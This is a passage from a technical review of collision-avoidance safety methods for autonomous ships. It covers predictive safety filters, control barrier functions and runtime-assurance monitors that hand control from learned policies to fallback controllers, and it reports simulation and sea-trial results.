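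Vaaler and colleagues limit only the ship's velocities at the end of the plan. If these lie within the ellipsoid, the simple controller should be able to keep the ship within the distance d_f of the plan's endpoint, and the additional margin then keeps it clear of the obstacles. The plan may end with the ship at any heading and any position relative to its intended route, which leaves the policy as much freedom as possible.

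### Where the guarantee stops

Vaaler and colleagues prove that the ship's terminal set is invariant only for the linearised equations, and they leave out the nonlinear part of the drag when they compute the set. They argue that this omission is harmless for forward motion and nearly always harmless for sideways motion, but that the set may have to shrink to allow for the nonlinear drag's effect on turning. They recommend checking the set against the nonlinear equations and refer readers to the racing paper for the procedure, but they report no result of this check for the ship.

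They linearise around a steady state of full speed ahead, where the ship's velocity is constant but its position keeps changing. The ship then does not remain within a fixed distance of any point, so it is also hard to see how a set computed around that state ensures that the ship stays within d_f of where the plan ends.

Even a correct terminal set would protect the ship only from stationary obstacles, such as islands, because the terminal condition uses the obstacles' positions at the end of the 25 seconds and ignores any later movement. Another ship moving at half a metre per second would cross the 5-metre margin in ten seconds. The argument for recursive feasibility therefore fails for moving obstacles, because the step added to the end of the old plan may no longer be safe.

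Within the 25 seconds, the filter assumes that every other ship will hold its course and speed. The researchers acknowledge that this may be wrong and rely on a large enough safety distance to allow for the error. The filter has no equivalent of the shield's emergency test, which drops this assumption.

Wind and current add more uncertainty. The filter uses an estimate of both in its equations of motion, but unlike the original method, it does not narrow the constraints along the plan. Vaaler and colleagues name adding this narrowing as a main task for future research.

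Any of these errors can put the ship in a state where no plan satisfies every constraint. With strict constraints, the solver would then return no command, just when the ship most needs one. The researchers therefore make the distance and velocity constraints soft, so that a plan can violate them but incurs a penalty. The solver can then always return a command, but the command alone no longer shows that the ship is safe. It may be the first step of a plan that meets every constraint, or of the least bad unsafe plan. To tell these cases apart, the software would have to check how much the plan violates the constraints.

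Softening the constraints also does not guarantee that the ship will return to safety. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) shows how to ensure recovery. At each step, the method first computes the smallest violation that any plan could achieve, then looks for the command closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the violation at that minimum. With ordinary soft constraints, the violation might never disappear. The method therefore tightens the constraints a little more at each step of the plan and adds a function that measures how far the plan's final state lies outside the terminal set. The total violation then decreases from one step to the next until the system reaches a state from which a plan without violations exists. The proof assumes that the model is accurate during the recovery, and the tests were simulations of a simple linear system and a road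 vehicle.

### Results in random scenarios

Vaaler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation to train policies with and without the filter, then tested each in 100 episodes per setting. In the three synthetic settings, the ship had to follow a 500-metre path, which obstacles could block. In the third, the current could reach about 20 per cent of the ship's maximum speed, and the disturbing forces about 20 per cent of its maximum thrust. The other three settings use terrain from the Trondheim fjord and recorded ship traffic.

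| Setting | Obstacles | Collisions per 100 episodes, with filter | Collisions per 100 episodes, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 8 fixed | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2 | 5 fixed, 5 moving | 0 | 4 |
| Case 3 | As in case 2, with current and disturbing forces | 0 | 5 |
| Trondheim | Ships crossing the route | 0 | 17 |
| Agdenes | Two-way traffic in a narrow entrance | 1 | Higher |
| Sørbuøya | Hundreds of small islands | 2 | Higher |

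In each synthetic case, the difference was two to five collisions in 100 episodes, which could be due to chance. Across all three cases, there were 11 collisions in 300 episodes without the filter and none in 300 with it, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The true collision rate with the filter could still be as high as about one per cent.

The comparison is fair in the first case, where nothing else moves. In the other cases, the filter receives the velocities of other ships and the unfiltered policy does not. Vaaler and colleagues call this slightly unfair but explain that more inputs would make the policy slower to train and perhaps worse. The extra information matters, because some collisions still occurred during training in the second case when the filter relied on LiDAR alone. Some of the filter's advantage in moving traffic may come from better data about other ships, but the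 experiment cannot measure how much. A fairer test would give the unfiltered policy the same velocities.

In the synthetic cases, the filtered policy completed every episode and mostly chose paths similar to those of the unfiltered one. Policies trained with the filter and a penalty for collision risk also learned to avoid obstacles themselves, since they still avoided most of them after the researchers switched the filter off.

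### Recorded traffic and islands

For the tests in the fjord, the researchers trained the policies for two million steps in random scenarios like those of the third case. The other ships followed their recorded tracks and did not try to avoid the simulated ship, which makes these tests harsher than normal traffic.

The Trondheim setting gives the clearest evidence that combining the filter with extra data works. The unfiltered policy collided in 17 per cent of episodes and the filtered one in none. The filtered policy deviated more from the planned route on average, partly because of a single episode in which the ship probably tried to pass ahead of a crossing vessel, failed, and ended up running parallel to it for several hundred metres.

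The collision at Agdenes shows what can happen when the constant-velocity prediction is wrong. Another ship was on course to cross ahead of the simulated ship at a safe distance. It then turned to starboard, towards the simulated ship, following the real vessel's recorded track. By then the two were too close for the simulated ship to get clear with its available thrust and turning ability. A filter that allowed for such turns would have had to act earlier or keep further away, which is difficult in a narrow entrance with traffic in both directions.

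At Sørbuøya the filtered policy collided twice, and Vaaler and colleagues say the complexity of these settings makes the exact causes difficult to identify. In other episodes there, the ship avoided a collision but never reached its goal. The safety margins help explain this. The ship's centre must stay at least 13 metres from every detected point on the shore (the 8-metre circle plus the 5-metre safety distance), so the ship cannot pass between two islands less than 26 metres apart without violating the constraint, although it is little more than a metre long.

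When islands block the way ahead and to both sides, the ship has to turn round and move away from its goal to find another route. The policy had seldom met such dead ends in training and had probably not learned to do this. The filter cannot find the route either, because its objective does not include the ship's goal. It can only keep the ship from hitting the islands while the policy goes on proposing commands that don't lead out of the dead end. A real ship in this position would need a different planner or a human to get it out.

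### The digital twin and physical trials

In *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation*, Menges, Von Brandis and Rasheed (2024) put the same type of filter into a digital twin, a virtual copy of a vessel and its surroundings that takes in real data. They built it in the Unity game engine with a three-dimensional map of the Trondheim fjord. The twin receives live weather data and signals from the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position and movement by radio.

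The researchers added software to estimate other ships' positions and velocities instead of assuming they are available. It fits an ellipse to the LiDAR points from each ship, and a Kalman filter combines the result with the AIS data and predicts the ship's path. The LiDAR data are simulated, with added noise. The tracking depends on the LiDAR between AIS messages, which arrive only about once a minute. In that time, a ship making the hard turn from the earlier shield example, at 0.018 radians per second, would change its heading by more than 60 degrees.

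The predictions were fairly accurate on open water but could become unstable near the coast. Menges and colleagues suspect the game engine or the constant-velocity assumption. The instability is a serious weakness for a filter that relies on these predictions, because narrow coastal waters leave the least room for error. As in the earlier paper, only the filter with information about moving obstacles prevented every collision in training. The twin was not connected to a real vessel, so this work did not test the filter on the water.

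Tearle and colleagues tested a closely related filter on a 1:28 scale car, which gives some idea of what might carry over to ships. The filter kept the car on a track 80 centimetres wide while a person with a joystick deliberately failed to steer round corners, and later while a neural network learned to drive. The network needed almost no major corrections by its fifth round of training. The trial showed that the filter's calculation can run fast enough on real hardware, in this case 80 times a second. But a motion-capture system measured the car's position, there was no other traffic, and a car responds to its controls much faster than a ship.

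Gonzalez-Garcia, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a robot vessel on the water in narrow spaces in *Safe Motion Planning and Control Using Predictive and Adaptive Barrier Methods*. Their system surrounds each obstacle with an ellipse and adjusts its size to the vessel's relative position and orientation, so that the safety margin does not block a passage unnecessarily. The vessel got through narrow gaps and out of potential deadlocks, the kind of situation in which the filtered policy failed at Sørbuøya. Unlike most merchant ships, it could control its motion in every horizontal direction. The system also planned its own route instead of correcting a learned policy. Model predictive control supplied the approximate plan, and control barrier functions kept the vessel safe as it followed it.

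## How do control barrier functions keep a ship clear of others?

A control barrier function is a formula that gives a positive number when a ship is safe and a negative number when it is not. A filter that uses one calculates how fast the number is falling and corrects the policy's command if the fall is too fast. Unlike a predictive safety filter, it does not plan a trajectory, so any foresight has to be built into the formula.

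### The barrier condition

Let x stand for the state of an encounter, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of the ships. The designer chooses a function h(x), and the safe set contains every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. For two ships, h could be their separation minus the smallest separation the designer will accept. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, give the standard definition: h is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, at least one command u within the vessel's limits satisfies

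ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes. In the simplest version α is a positive constant, measured per second.

The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit gets stricter as h gets smaller. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, h may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least h₀e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. A ship that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

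The filter looks for the permitted command that is nearest to the one the policy proposes, u_L:

minimise (u − u_L)ᵀ Q (u − u_L)
subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x) and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

The matrix Q weights changes to thrust and steering, as W does in the predictive filter. In the models these filters use, ḣ depends linearly on the command, so on a graph of thrust against rudder, the condition rules out everything on one side of a straight line. Each additional ship adds another line. Finding the nearest point in the remaining area is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve in a fraction of a millisecond.

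### How early the filter acts

Suppose two ships approach each other head-on at a combined 10 metres per second, and h is their separation d minus 500 metres. While neither ship manoeuvres, h falls by 10 metres every second, so the condition becomes

−10 ≥ −α(d − 500), or d ≥ 500 + 10/α

With α = 0.005 per second, the filter first acts at 2,500 metres, when the ships are 200 seconds from the 500-metre limit at their present closing speed. With α = 0.002 per second, it first acts at 5,500 metres, when they are 500 seconds from the limit at that speed. These times equal 1/α, so α sets how many seconds before the limit the ship starts to manoeuvre.

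The filter then lets the ships keep approaching, but more and more slowly. With α = 0.005, they may close at up to 5 metres per second when 1,500 metres apart, but only 1 metre per second when 700 metres apart.

A small α produces the early action that the COLREGs require, but it also makes the filter intervene in harmless encounters. Suppose the same two ships would pass each other 1,000 metres apart on their current courses, twice the limit. The filter would still intervene at about 2,300 metres with α = 0.005 and at about 5,400 metres with α = 0.002, because this h depends only on the ships' present separation, not on the distance at the closest point of approach.

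If α is too large, the ship cannot respond in time. With α = 0.02, the filter first acts at 1,000 metres, 50 seconds before the ship would reach the limit. The 175-metre ship from the earlier example may need about a minute to turn by ten degrees. No command could slow such a ship's approach enough, so h is not a control barrier function for that ship with this α.

### Why the rudder complicates the condition

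A rudder changes a ship's position only gradually, by changing its heading. In a simple model, the ship travels in the direction it points, and the command sets its acceleration and turning rate. The rate at which its distance from another ship changes then depends on its speed and heading, but not on its turning rate.

If h depends only on the distance between the ships, the turning rate doesn't appear in ḣ, so turning the rudder doesn't affect whether a command satisfies the condition. The filter can then only slow the ship down. Merchant ships can't stop or reverse quickly, but *Safety-Critical Control of Nonholonomic Vehicles in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* (2023) warns that barriers based on a minimum distance can make a vehicle do either.

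The quadratic program may also have no solution. Avoiding one nearby ship may require a turn to starboard while avoiding another requires a turn to port, or the condition may require more thrust than the engine can produce. Designers often soften the conditions with slack variables, as in the predictive filter, but the resulting command may then be unsafe.

Some researchers reduce these problems by moving the barrier to a different part of the control system. *Unifying Reactive Collision Avoidance and Control Allocation for Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2021) puts it in the control allocation, the software that divides the required force among a vessel's thrusters, so the same calculation can account for each thruster's limits. *Maneuvering with safety guarantees using control barrier functions* (2021) applies it earlier, to the guidance commands that a lower-level controller then follows. That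 controller can correct for steady disturbances such as current without interference from the barrier.

### Barriers that account for turning

A higher-order barrier lets the program use the rudder by applying the condition twice. The designer defines a second function, h₁ = ḣ + α₁h, and requires ḣ₁ ≥ −α₂h₁. As long as h₁ stays positive, the original condition holds. Because ḣ depends on the ship's heading, ḣ₁ depends on its turning rate, which the rudder affects. The formula does not include the limit on how fast the ship can turn, so the designer has to tune α₁ and α₂ until the ship can meet the condition. Trende and Ögren consider this a weakness of most earlier designs.

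The rudder also loses its influence when the other ship is dead ahead, because a small turn to either side hardly changes how fast the ships approach each other. The program then has no basis for choosing a side. *Relaxed Control Barrier Function Based Control for Closest Approach by Underactuated USVs* describes a remedy called a synergistic barrier, which biases the choice towards one side.

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if both ships held their course and speed. A barrier function built on it keeps the ship's velocity out of that set, so it accounts for the ships' predicted paths. With a 500-metre limit, two ships due to pass 1,000 metres apart would not trigger it. The method suits vessels that must keep moving forward, but it assumes that the other ship will not manoeuvre.

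The turning-circle barrier includes the ship's turning ability in the formula. Lee, Park and Kim (2025) introduced it in *Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function for Efficient Collision Avoidance of Nonholonomic Vehicles*. For a turn to starboard, it is

h_R = ‖c_R − o‖ − (R + s), with R = v / r_max

Here v is the ship's speed, r_max is its maximum turning rate, and R is the radius of its tightest turn. The point c_R is the centre of the circle the ship would follow in that turn, o is the other ship's position, and s is the sum of the two ships' safety radii. If h_R is positive, a hard turn to starboard would keep the ship clear.

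A ship moving at 8 metres per second with a maximum turning rate of 0.018 radians per second has a turning radius of 444 metres. Suppose a stationary obstacle lies dead ahead and s is 500 metres. The centre of the turning circle is 444 metres to starboard, and h_R reaches zero when the obstacle is 833 metres away, the last point at which a hard turn would keep the ship 500 metres clear. At 600 metres, a barrier based on separation would still be positive, although the ship could no longer stay 500 metres away by turning.

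During the hardest turn, the ship circles c_R, so c_R stays fixed and h_R stops falling. An allowed command therefore always exists if the obstacle is stationary and the ship can reach its full turning rate immediately. Another ship can still move toward the circle, so the argument does not cover traffic in general.

A matching formula, h_L, covers turns to port. Choosing between h_L and h_R lets the designer build in the COLREGs, which a plain distance barrier cannot do because it treats both sides alike. In *Efficient COLREGs-Compliant Collision Avoidance using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2025), software classifies the encounter, then applies h_L if the ship should avoid the other on the left and h_R in every other case. In simulations, making the circle larger than the ship's tightest turn produced earlier and smoother manoeuvres.

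A real ship takes time to build up a turn. *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (Lee, 2026) therefore combines the barrier with a trajectory planner whose model includes this delay. The planner considers passing each of the nearest ships on either side, which gives eight combinations for three ships. It optimises a trajectory for each combination in parallel and follows the best feasible one. In simulated traffic, this led to fewer safety violations than choosing a side for each ship in advance. The method is a complete planner and does not correct a policy's commands.

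A backup barrier applies the same idea to any emergency manoeuvre. The designer chooses a manoeuvre, such as a hard turn followed by a steady course away from the traffic. At each step, the computer simulates the manoeuvre from the present state and sets h to the smallest clearance along the simulated path. If h is positive and the path ends somewhere safe, the ship can still escape by performing the manoeuvre. The turning-circle barrier is essentially a special case that uses geometry instead of simulation. A backup barrier can use a more realistic ship model and respects the ship's limits automatically, but the simulations take more computing time.

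### Early ship applications

Thyri, Basso and colleagues applied control barrier functions to ships in 2020, in a paper that later became part of Thyri's doctoral thesis (2022). Their barrier keeps the vessel out of a region around every other ship, called the target ship domain. The thesis develops a domain that depends on the type of encounter, the ships' relative velocity and the space available. Its shape ensures that a vessel staying outside it also obeys the rules on overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters.

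The 2020 method corrects the commands of a conventional trajectory-tracking controller. According to *Learning Optimal Guidance Schemes with Safety Guarantees for Underactuated Marine Vehicles* (Foseid, Basso and colleagues, 2024), the method assumes the vessel's dynamics are fully known and that the vessel can produce force in every horizontal direction. Such a vessel can move sideways without turning first, so it avoids the rudder problem. A companion paper by Basso, Thyri and colleagues (2020) allows for unknown ocean currents. Thyri also tested some of the thesis's algorithms on a full-scale electric passenger ferry, which tracked other vessels by radar and LiDAR.

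Foseid and colleagues put a neural network inside a barrier-based controller instead of filtering the network's output. One term in their steering formula contains a function, and the formula guarantees that the vessel avoids collisions for any function of a certain type. A network can therefore learn that function to improve performance without invalidating the proof. The network has much less freedom than a learned navigation policy.

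### A hydrofoil that cannot brake

Trende and Ögren designed a barrier for Evolo, an autonomous hydrofoil boat that works efficiently only within a narrow range of speeds. They treat its speed as constant, so the boat has to avoid obstacles by turning. Their filter corrects a conventional heading controller.

The method represents each obstacle as a straight line that the boat must not cross. For a stationary line, the barrier is

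h = distance to the line − δ − R(1 − cos β)

Here δ is the radius of the boat plus any added margin, R is the turning radius, and β is the angle through which the boat must turn to run parallel to the line. When Evolo travels at 5 metres per second and turns at 0.5 radians per second, its turning radius is 10 metres. It needs 10 metres of room if it is heading straight at the line, but only about 1.3 metres if it approaches at 30 degrees and turns the shorter way.

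A longer formula covers moving lines. Trende and Ögren prove that the safe set is as large as possible, meaning that if h is negative for both turning directions, no steering command can keep the boat from crossing the line. They assume that the boat can reach its full turning rate instantly and that the line does not approach faster than the boat can move.

A straight line also blocks a lot of open water beside a round obstacle. The filter therefore tries 12 lines at different angles, solves a quadratic program for each, and uses the solution that changes the original command least. The researchers compared this method with three others in 500 simulated runs each. The boat moved at 0.8 metres per second and had to cross 60 metres of water while an obstacle with a radius of 9 metres moved across its path.

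| Barrier | Average delay | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 lines | 6.8 s | 0.1 m |
| One line, facing the boat | 10.3 s | 2.0 m |
| Synergistic higher-order | 33.3 s | 0.7 m |
| Higher-order | 34.5 s | 0.8 m |

The boat collided with a few slightly slower obstacles when using the synergistic barrier, but with no slower obstacles when using the other three methods. The averages also include obstacles faster than the boat, which the proof does not cover. The delays of the two higher-order barriers varied greatly from run to run. Trende and Ögren took the settings for these barriers from an earlier paper, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

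At sea, Evolo avoided both a stationary obstacle and one moving at 1 metre per second. It kept further away than in the simulations, probably because the real boat did not respond to steering commands exactly as the model predicted. A different model error could instead have brought it closer to the obstacle. The method does not yet include the COLREGs.

### Mixed fleets and worst-case assumptions

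Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, put a barrier filter on small uncrewed vessels that do not share their plans. Other vessels, including crewed ones, may do anything within known limits on speed and turning rate. The filter calculates the worst effect that each of them could have on h and requires the vessel's own command to compensate for it:

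(own effect on ḣ) + (worst possible effect of the other vessel) ≥ −αh

This makes the filter more cautious. In the head-on example above, suppose each ship contributes 5 metres per second to the closing speed, and the filter allows for the other ship suddenly approaching at 10. With α = 0.005, the filter would first act at 3,500 metres instead of 2,500.

The barrier measures distance from a point 2 metres ahead of the vessel's pivot point. This gives the rudder some influence, because the point moves sideways when the vessel turns. The guarantee holds only if the vessel can move its point at least as fast as any neighbour can move its own, and Paine and colleagues ensure this by placing the point far enough forward. For the merchant ship with the 444-metre turning radius, the same rule would put the point at least 444 metres ahead if the other ship were equally fast. The safety radius would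 have to be larger still, so the method suits small, agile craft much better than large ships.

The filter corrects a conventional system. In that system, software modules called behaviours score possible headings and speeds, and one behaviour scores them according to the COLREGs. A solver picks the best combination, and a standard controller turns it into thrust and steering commands. In the simulations, the vessels started around a circle 64 metres wide and all crossed it at the same time, at 1 to 2 metres per second. The researchers ran 100,000 encounters for each of three arrangements.

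| | COLREGs behaviour only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (closer than 3 m) | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Near misses (closer than 10 m) | 929 | 174 | 13 |
| Extra time per crossing | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| Extra distance per crossing | 3.6% | 25% | 5.4% |

The filter alone prevented every collision but sent the vessels on much longer detours. Adding the COLREGs behaviour removed most of the detours and all but 13 of the near misses. The behaviour starts to influence the course when another vessel is 30 metres away. With the researchers' settings, the barrier condition would first restrict two vessels closing at 4 metres per second when they are about 20 metres apart, so the behaviour probably resolved most encounters before the filter had to act.

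The near misses also show that the safety guarantee did not always hold. The barrier was meant to keep the forward points 15 metres apart, which would keep the vessels at least 11 metres apart. Every near miss broke that limit. The simulations included random disturbances that the filter's model left out, and the filter used slack variables whenever its program had no solution.

Paine and colleagues then ran three different uncrewed vessels on the water for about an hour alongside a boat whose human driver sometimes deliberately ignored the COLREGs. The uncrewed vessels avoided it and each other. With the filter alone, the largest one made several sharp turns before turning round completely, which matches the long detours in the simulations.

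### A barrier filter under evolved behaviours

Of the marine filters described here, only the one tested in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution* (Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues, 2026) corrected commands that came partly from a learned policy. Teams of small vessels had to reach simulated swimmers in an area of 100 by 60 metres. Each vessel's neural network had two small hidden layers and used information about swimmers and other vessels in eight sectors to output a heading and a speed.

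The researchers trained the networks by evolution instead of reinforcement learning. They kept a population of 50 networks for each vessel, tested teams drawn from these populations in a simulator, and made altered copies of the successful networks. They credited a network only for rescues that the team would not have made without its vessel, which favored vessels that spread out. Training took 30,000 simulated missions.

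On the water, a solver combined the network's preferences with those of two behaviours, one for following the COLREGs and one for keeping the vessel in the area. The solver used a weighted sum, so a strong preference for reaching a swimmer could outweigh the COLREGs. The barrier filter then corrected the resulting commands to keep the vessels 13 metres apart, again assuming that the others might move in the worst possible way.

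Gonzalez and colleagues made seven runs with the evolved networks and seven with a hand-written rescue behaviour, using teams of four or eight vessels. In two of the runs with each method, a human driver deliberately obstructed the team. No vessels collided. With the evolved networks, vessels came within 8 metres of each other 21 times, including three times within 4 metres. With the hand-written behaviour, they came within 8 metres 30 times, including eight times within 4 metres.

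All 51 of these encounters violated the 13-metre limit. The river's current could push vessels together, and eight vessels shared a small area. Every run on the water used the filter, so the trials cannot show how many collisions it prevented. They suggest that the filter worked about as well with a learned policy as with a hand-written one, although seven runs of each are too few to detect a small difference.

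### Computation and assumptions compared with predictive filters

Barrier filters need less computing than methods that optimise a trajectory. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with six other ships, their turning-circle filter took an average of 0.14 milliseconds per step, compared with 23.35 milliseconds for a trajectory-optimising planner. The planner followed the intended route somewhat more closely, while the filter used less control effort. Both are fast enough for a ship, as is the predictive filter of Vaaler and colleagues, so the assumptions behind each method matter more than its speed. A predictive filter finds an avoidance manoeuvre itself, but it needs a model that is accurate over the whole plan and a safe set for the plan to end in. A barrier filter needs a formula that allows at least one command in every safe state, and the designer must prove in advance that it does so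 for the given ship and traffic.

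## When should a classical controller or a human take over from the learned policy?

Runtime assurance can take command away from the learned policy altogether, whereas shields and filters leave it in command and limit what it can do. A monitor checks the policy while it runs and switches control to a fallback controller when a set condition occurs. On a ship, the hardest part is timing the switch, because the fallback may need several minutes to get the ship clear of danger.

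### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed using a simple, reliable controller to protect a system from the faults of a complex controller. According to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, this arrangement had been named the Simplex architecture in 1998. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024) describe it as a type of runtime assurance in which the monitor responds by giving a trusted controller command of the whole system.

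Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove it for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component stops it from adding, deleting or changing items and then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

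A rudder command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to let the system carry out such a command as long as the simple controller could still keep the system stable from the resulting state. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

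### The aviation standard

The best-developed statement of the pattern is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. ASTM is a standards organisation, and its committee on uncrewed aircraft wrote the document for functions that have not gone through the usual aviation assurance process, including neural networks. The standard surrounds such a function with four components:

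- An input manager checks sensor data for invalid or inconsistent values before the other components use them.
- A safety monitor watches the function's output, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both.
- One or more recovery functions, the standard's term for fallbacks, can keep the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time.

The standard sets two limits. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, a recovery function takes over. The recovery function may then bring the aircraft back inside the threshold, hold it between the two limits, or be unable to keep it from crossing the outer limit, which means the safety system has failed.

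Designers must also identify the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can deal with it. They may use the system only in those conditions. A ship whose fallback works only in open water has no coverage in a harbour, however good its monitor is. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the protective components must meet the level of assurance that the function they guard would have needed without them.

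The standard's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents them from flying into the ground. The untrusted function here is the pilot. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. A large ship has no manoeuvre that would take it out of danger as quickly.

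Marine implementations are smaller in scope. *Safe Autonomy for Uncrewed Surface Vehicles Using Adaptive Control and Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a monitor tested on a Clearpath Heron, a small uncrewed boat. The monitor estimates the disturbances acting on the boat, calculates which states the boat could reach next, and checks in real time whether they are safe. The boat's main controller adapts to disturbances but is not a learned navigation policy.

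### The last safe moment to switch

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose two ships are closing at 10 metres per second and must stay at least 500 metres apart. The monitor needs 10 seconds to detect the problem, the transfer of control takes 20 seconds, and the fallback needs 180 seconds to complete its manoeuvre. The last safe range is

500 + 10 × (10 + 20 + 180) = 2,600 metres

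If the problem arises when the ships are 2,600 metres apart, the monitor detects it at 2,500 metres and the fallback takes over at 2,300 metres. By the end of the manoeuvre, the ships have reached the 500-metre limit. In the aviation standard's terms, 500 metres is the outer limit and 2,600 metres is the trigger threshold.

The calculation assumes a constant closing speed. This is cautious if the fallback turns the ship away early, but too optimistic if the other ship speeds up or turns towards it. If wind lengthened the manoeuvre by a minute, the ships could close another 600 metres, which is more than the whole margin. Two ships meeting head-on at 18 knots each would need about 4,400 metres instead of 2,600. ASTM therefore requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

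A monitor meant to enforce the COLREGs as well as prevent collisions needs an earlier trigger, because even a successful switch at 2,600 metres would probably come too late to comply with them. In the earlier crossing example, which has the same closing speed, the temporal-logic shield required the ship to give way from about 4,200 metres. If the policy had done nothing, the ship would have failed to give way for 190 seconds before the fallback took over at 2,300 metres.

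A fixed range is also a crude test, since many ships pass safely at less than 2,600 metres. A monitor can instead check directly whether the fallback would still work.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to these methods, describes designs that compute the fallback's trajectory while the system is running. If the trajectory is safe, the system stores it and can revert to the latest stored trajectory at any time.

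*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision. The approach could suit ships because their collision-avoidance planners are hard to verify in advance, though the checks would still depend on predictions of what other vessels will do.

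### What can trigger the switch

A predicted violation is the most direct trigger for a takeover, because it concerns the danger itself. *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles* (2024) calculates a risk index from the distance to an obstacle and the time and distance to the closest point of approach. The ship switches from following waypoints to avoiding the obstacle based on this index, which allows an earlier and smoother manoeuvre than a yes-or-no test. Any such trigger misses dangers that the sensors or the prediction leave out.

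A trigger based on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, can give much earlier warning. A chart or forecast can often show an hour ahead that the ship will enter a narrow channel or strong winds. Other exits from the domain come suddenly. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, consider it highly unlikely that automation can handle every encounter with several ships or with one that behaves erratically. They suggest that a rule-based system is probably the best way to detect when the automation is approaching its limits. A domain-based trigger does not catch mistakes the policy makes in conditions it should be able to handle.

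Murray and colleagues also propose handing over control when a neural network is uncertain. One way to estimate uncertainty is to run the same input through the network many times, leaving out different random weights each time. If the outputs vary widely, the network has probably seen too little similar data in training. They discuss this mainly for networks that recognise objects, but a steering network could use the same method. The runs can still agree on a wrong answer, so low uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving the policy in command.

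A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a safety proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) tests this on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline using a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The vehicle was safe if two assumptions both held. In the tests, a fin had a 33 per cent chance of getting stuck. When this happened, it limited the turning rate and violated one of the assumptions. On a surface ship, a similar monitor could raise an alarm when another vessel exceeds 19.4 knots, the maximum speed assumed in the shield's emergency test.

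When a sensor fails, switching to a fallback helps only if the fallback can work without that sensor. A fallback that uses the same failed radar has no more information about the traffic than the policy did. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces such shared failures.

A missed deadline is the easiest trigger to implement, because it needs only a timer. If the policy's command does not arrive on time, the fallback takes over. The timer detects a crashed or overloaded computer, but not a bad command that arrives on time.

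A ship will probably need several of these triggers, and they may call for different responses. ASTM requires a component that resolves such conflicts and selects a single source of commands. It also recommends setting a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that switches too readily makes the learned policy pointless.

### Returning control to the policy

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. On a long voyage, this would mean giving up the learned policy after a single alarm. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that returns control when the system is safe and stable again.

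Returning control to the learned policy too early can cause rapid switching, or chattering. Suppose the policy is steering the ship towards a collision and the fallback turns it to starboard. The predicted collision disappears, so the monitor returns control to the policy. The policy steers back towards its goal, the collision course reappears, and the fallback takes over again. The ship then makes a series of small turns, which the COLREGs discourage.

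The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the policy stricter than the condition for taking it away. A monitor might switch to the fallback when another ship comes within 2,600 metres, but return control only when that ship is past and clear, the distance is over 3,500 metres and increasing, and the policy's proposed commands have passed every check for a minute. The problem that triggered the switch must also be gone. After a sensor failure, for example, the fallback should keep control until the sensor works again, even if traffic is at a safe distance.

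Phan and colleagues retrain the network during operation after it proposes an unsafe command. They tested their method on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining could make a ship's policy safer over time, but the policy would no longer be the one inspectors had approved. For this reason, Murray and colleagues consider learning in service unrealistic for safety-certified vehicles.

### Planners that can act as fallbacks

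A collision-avoidance planner is the most capable type of automatic fallback, because it can keep the ship moving through traffic. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, developed an early example at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). It has three layers:

1. A high-level planner finds an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles, normally before departure.
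2. A mid-level planner uses model predictive control to adjust the route for moving ships and the COLREGs.
3. A short-term planner looks less far ahead and handles emergencies, including ships that ignore the rules.

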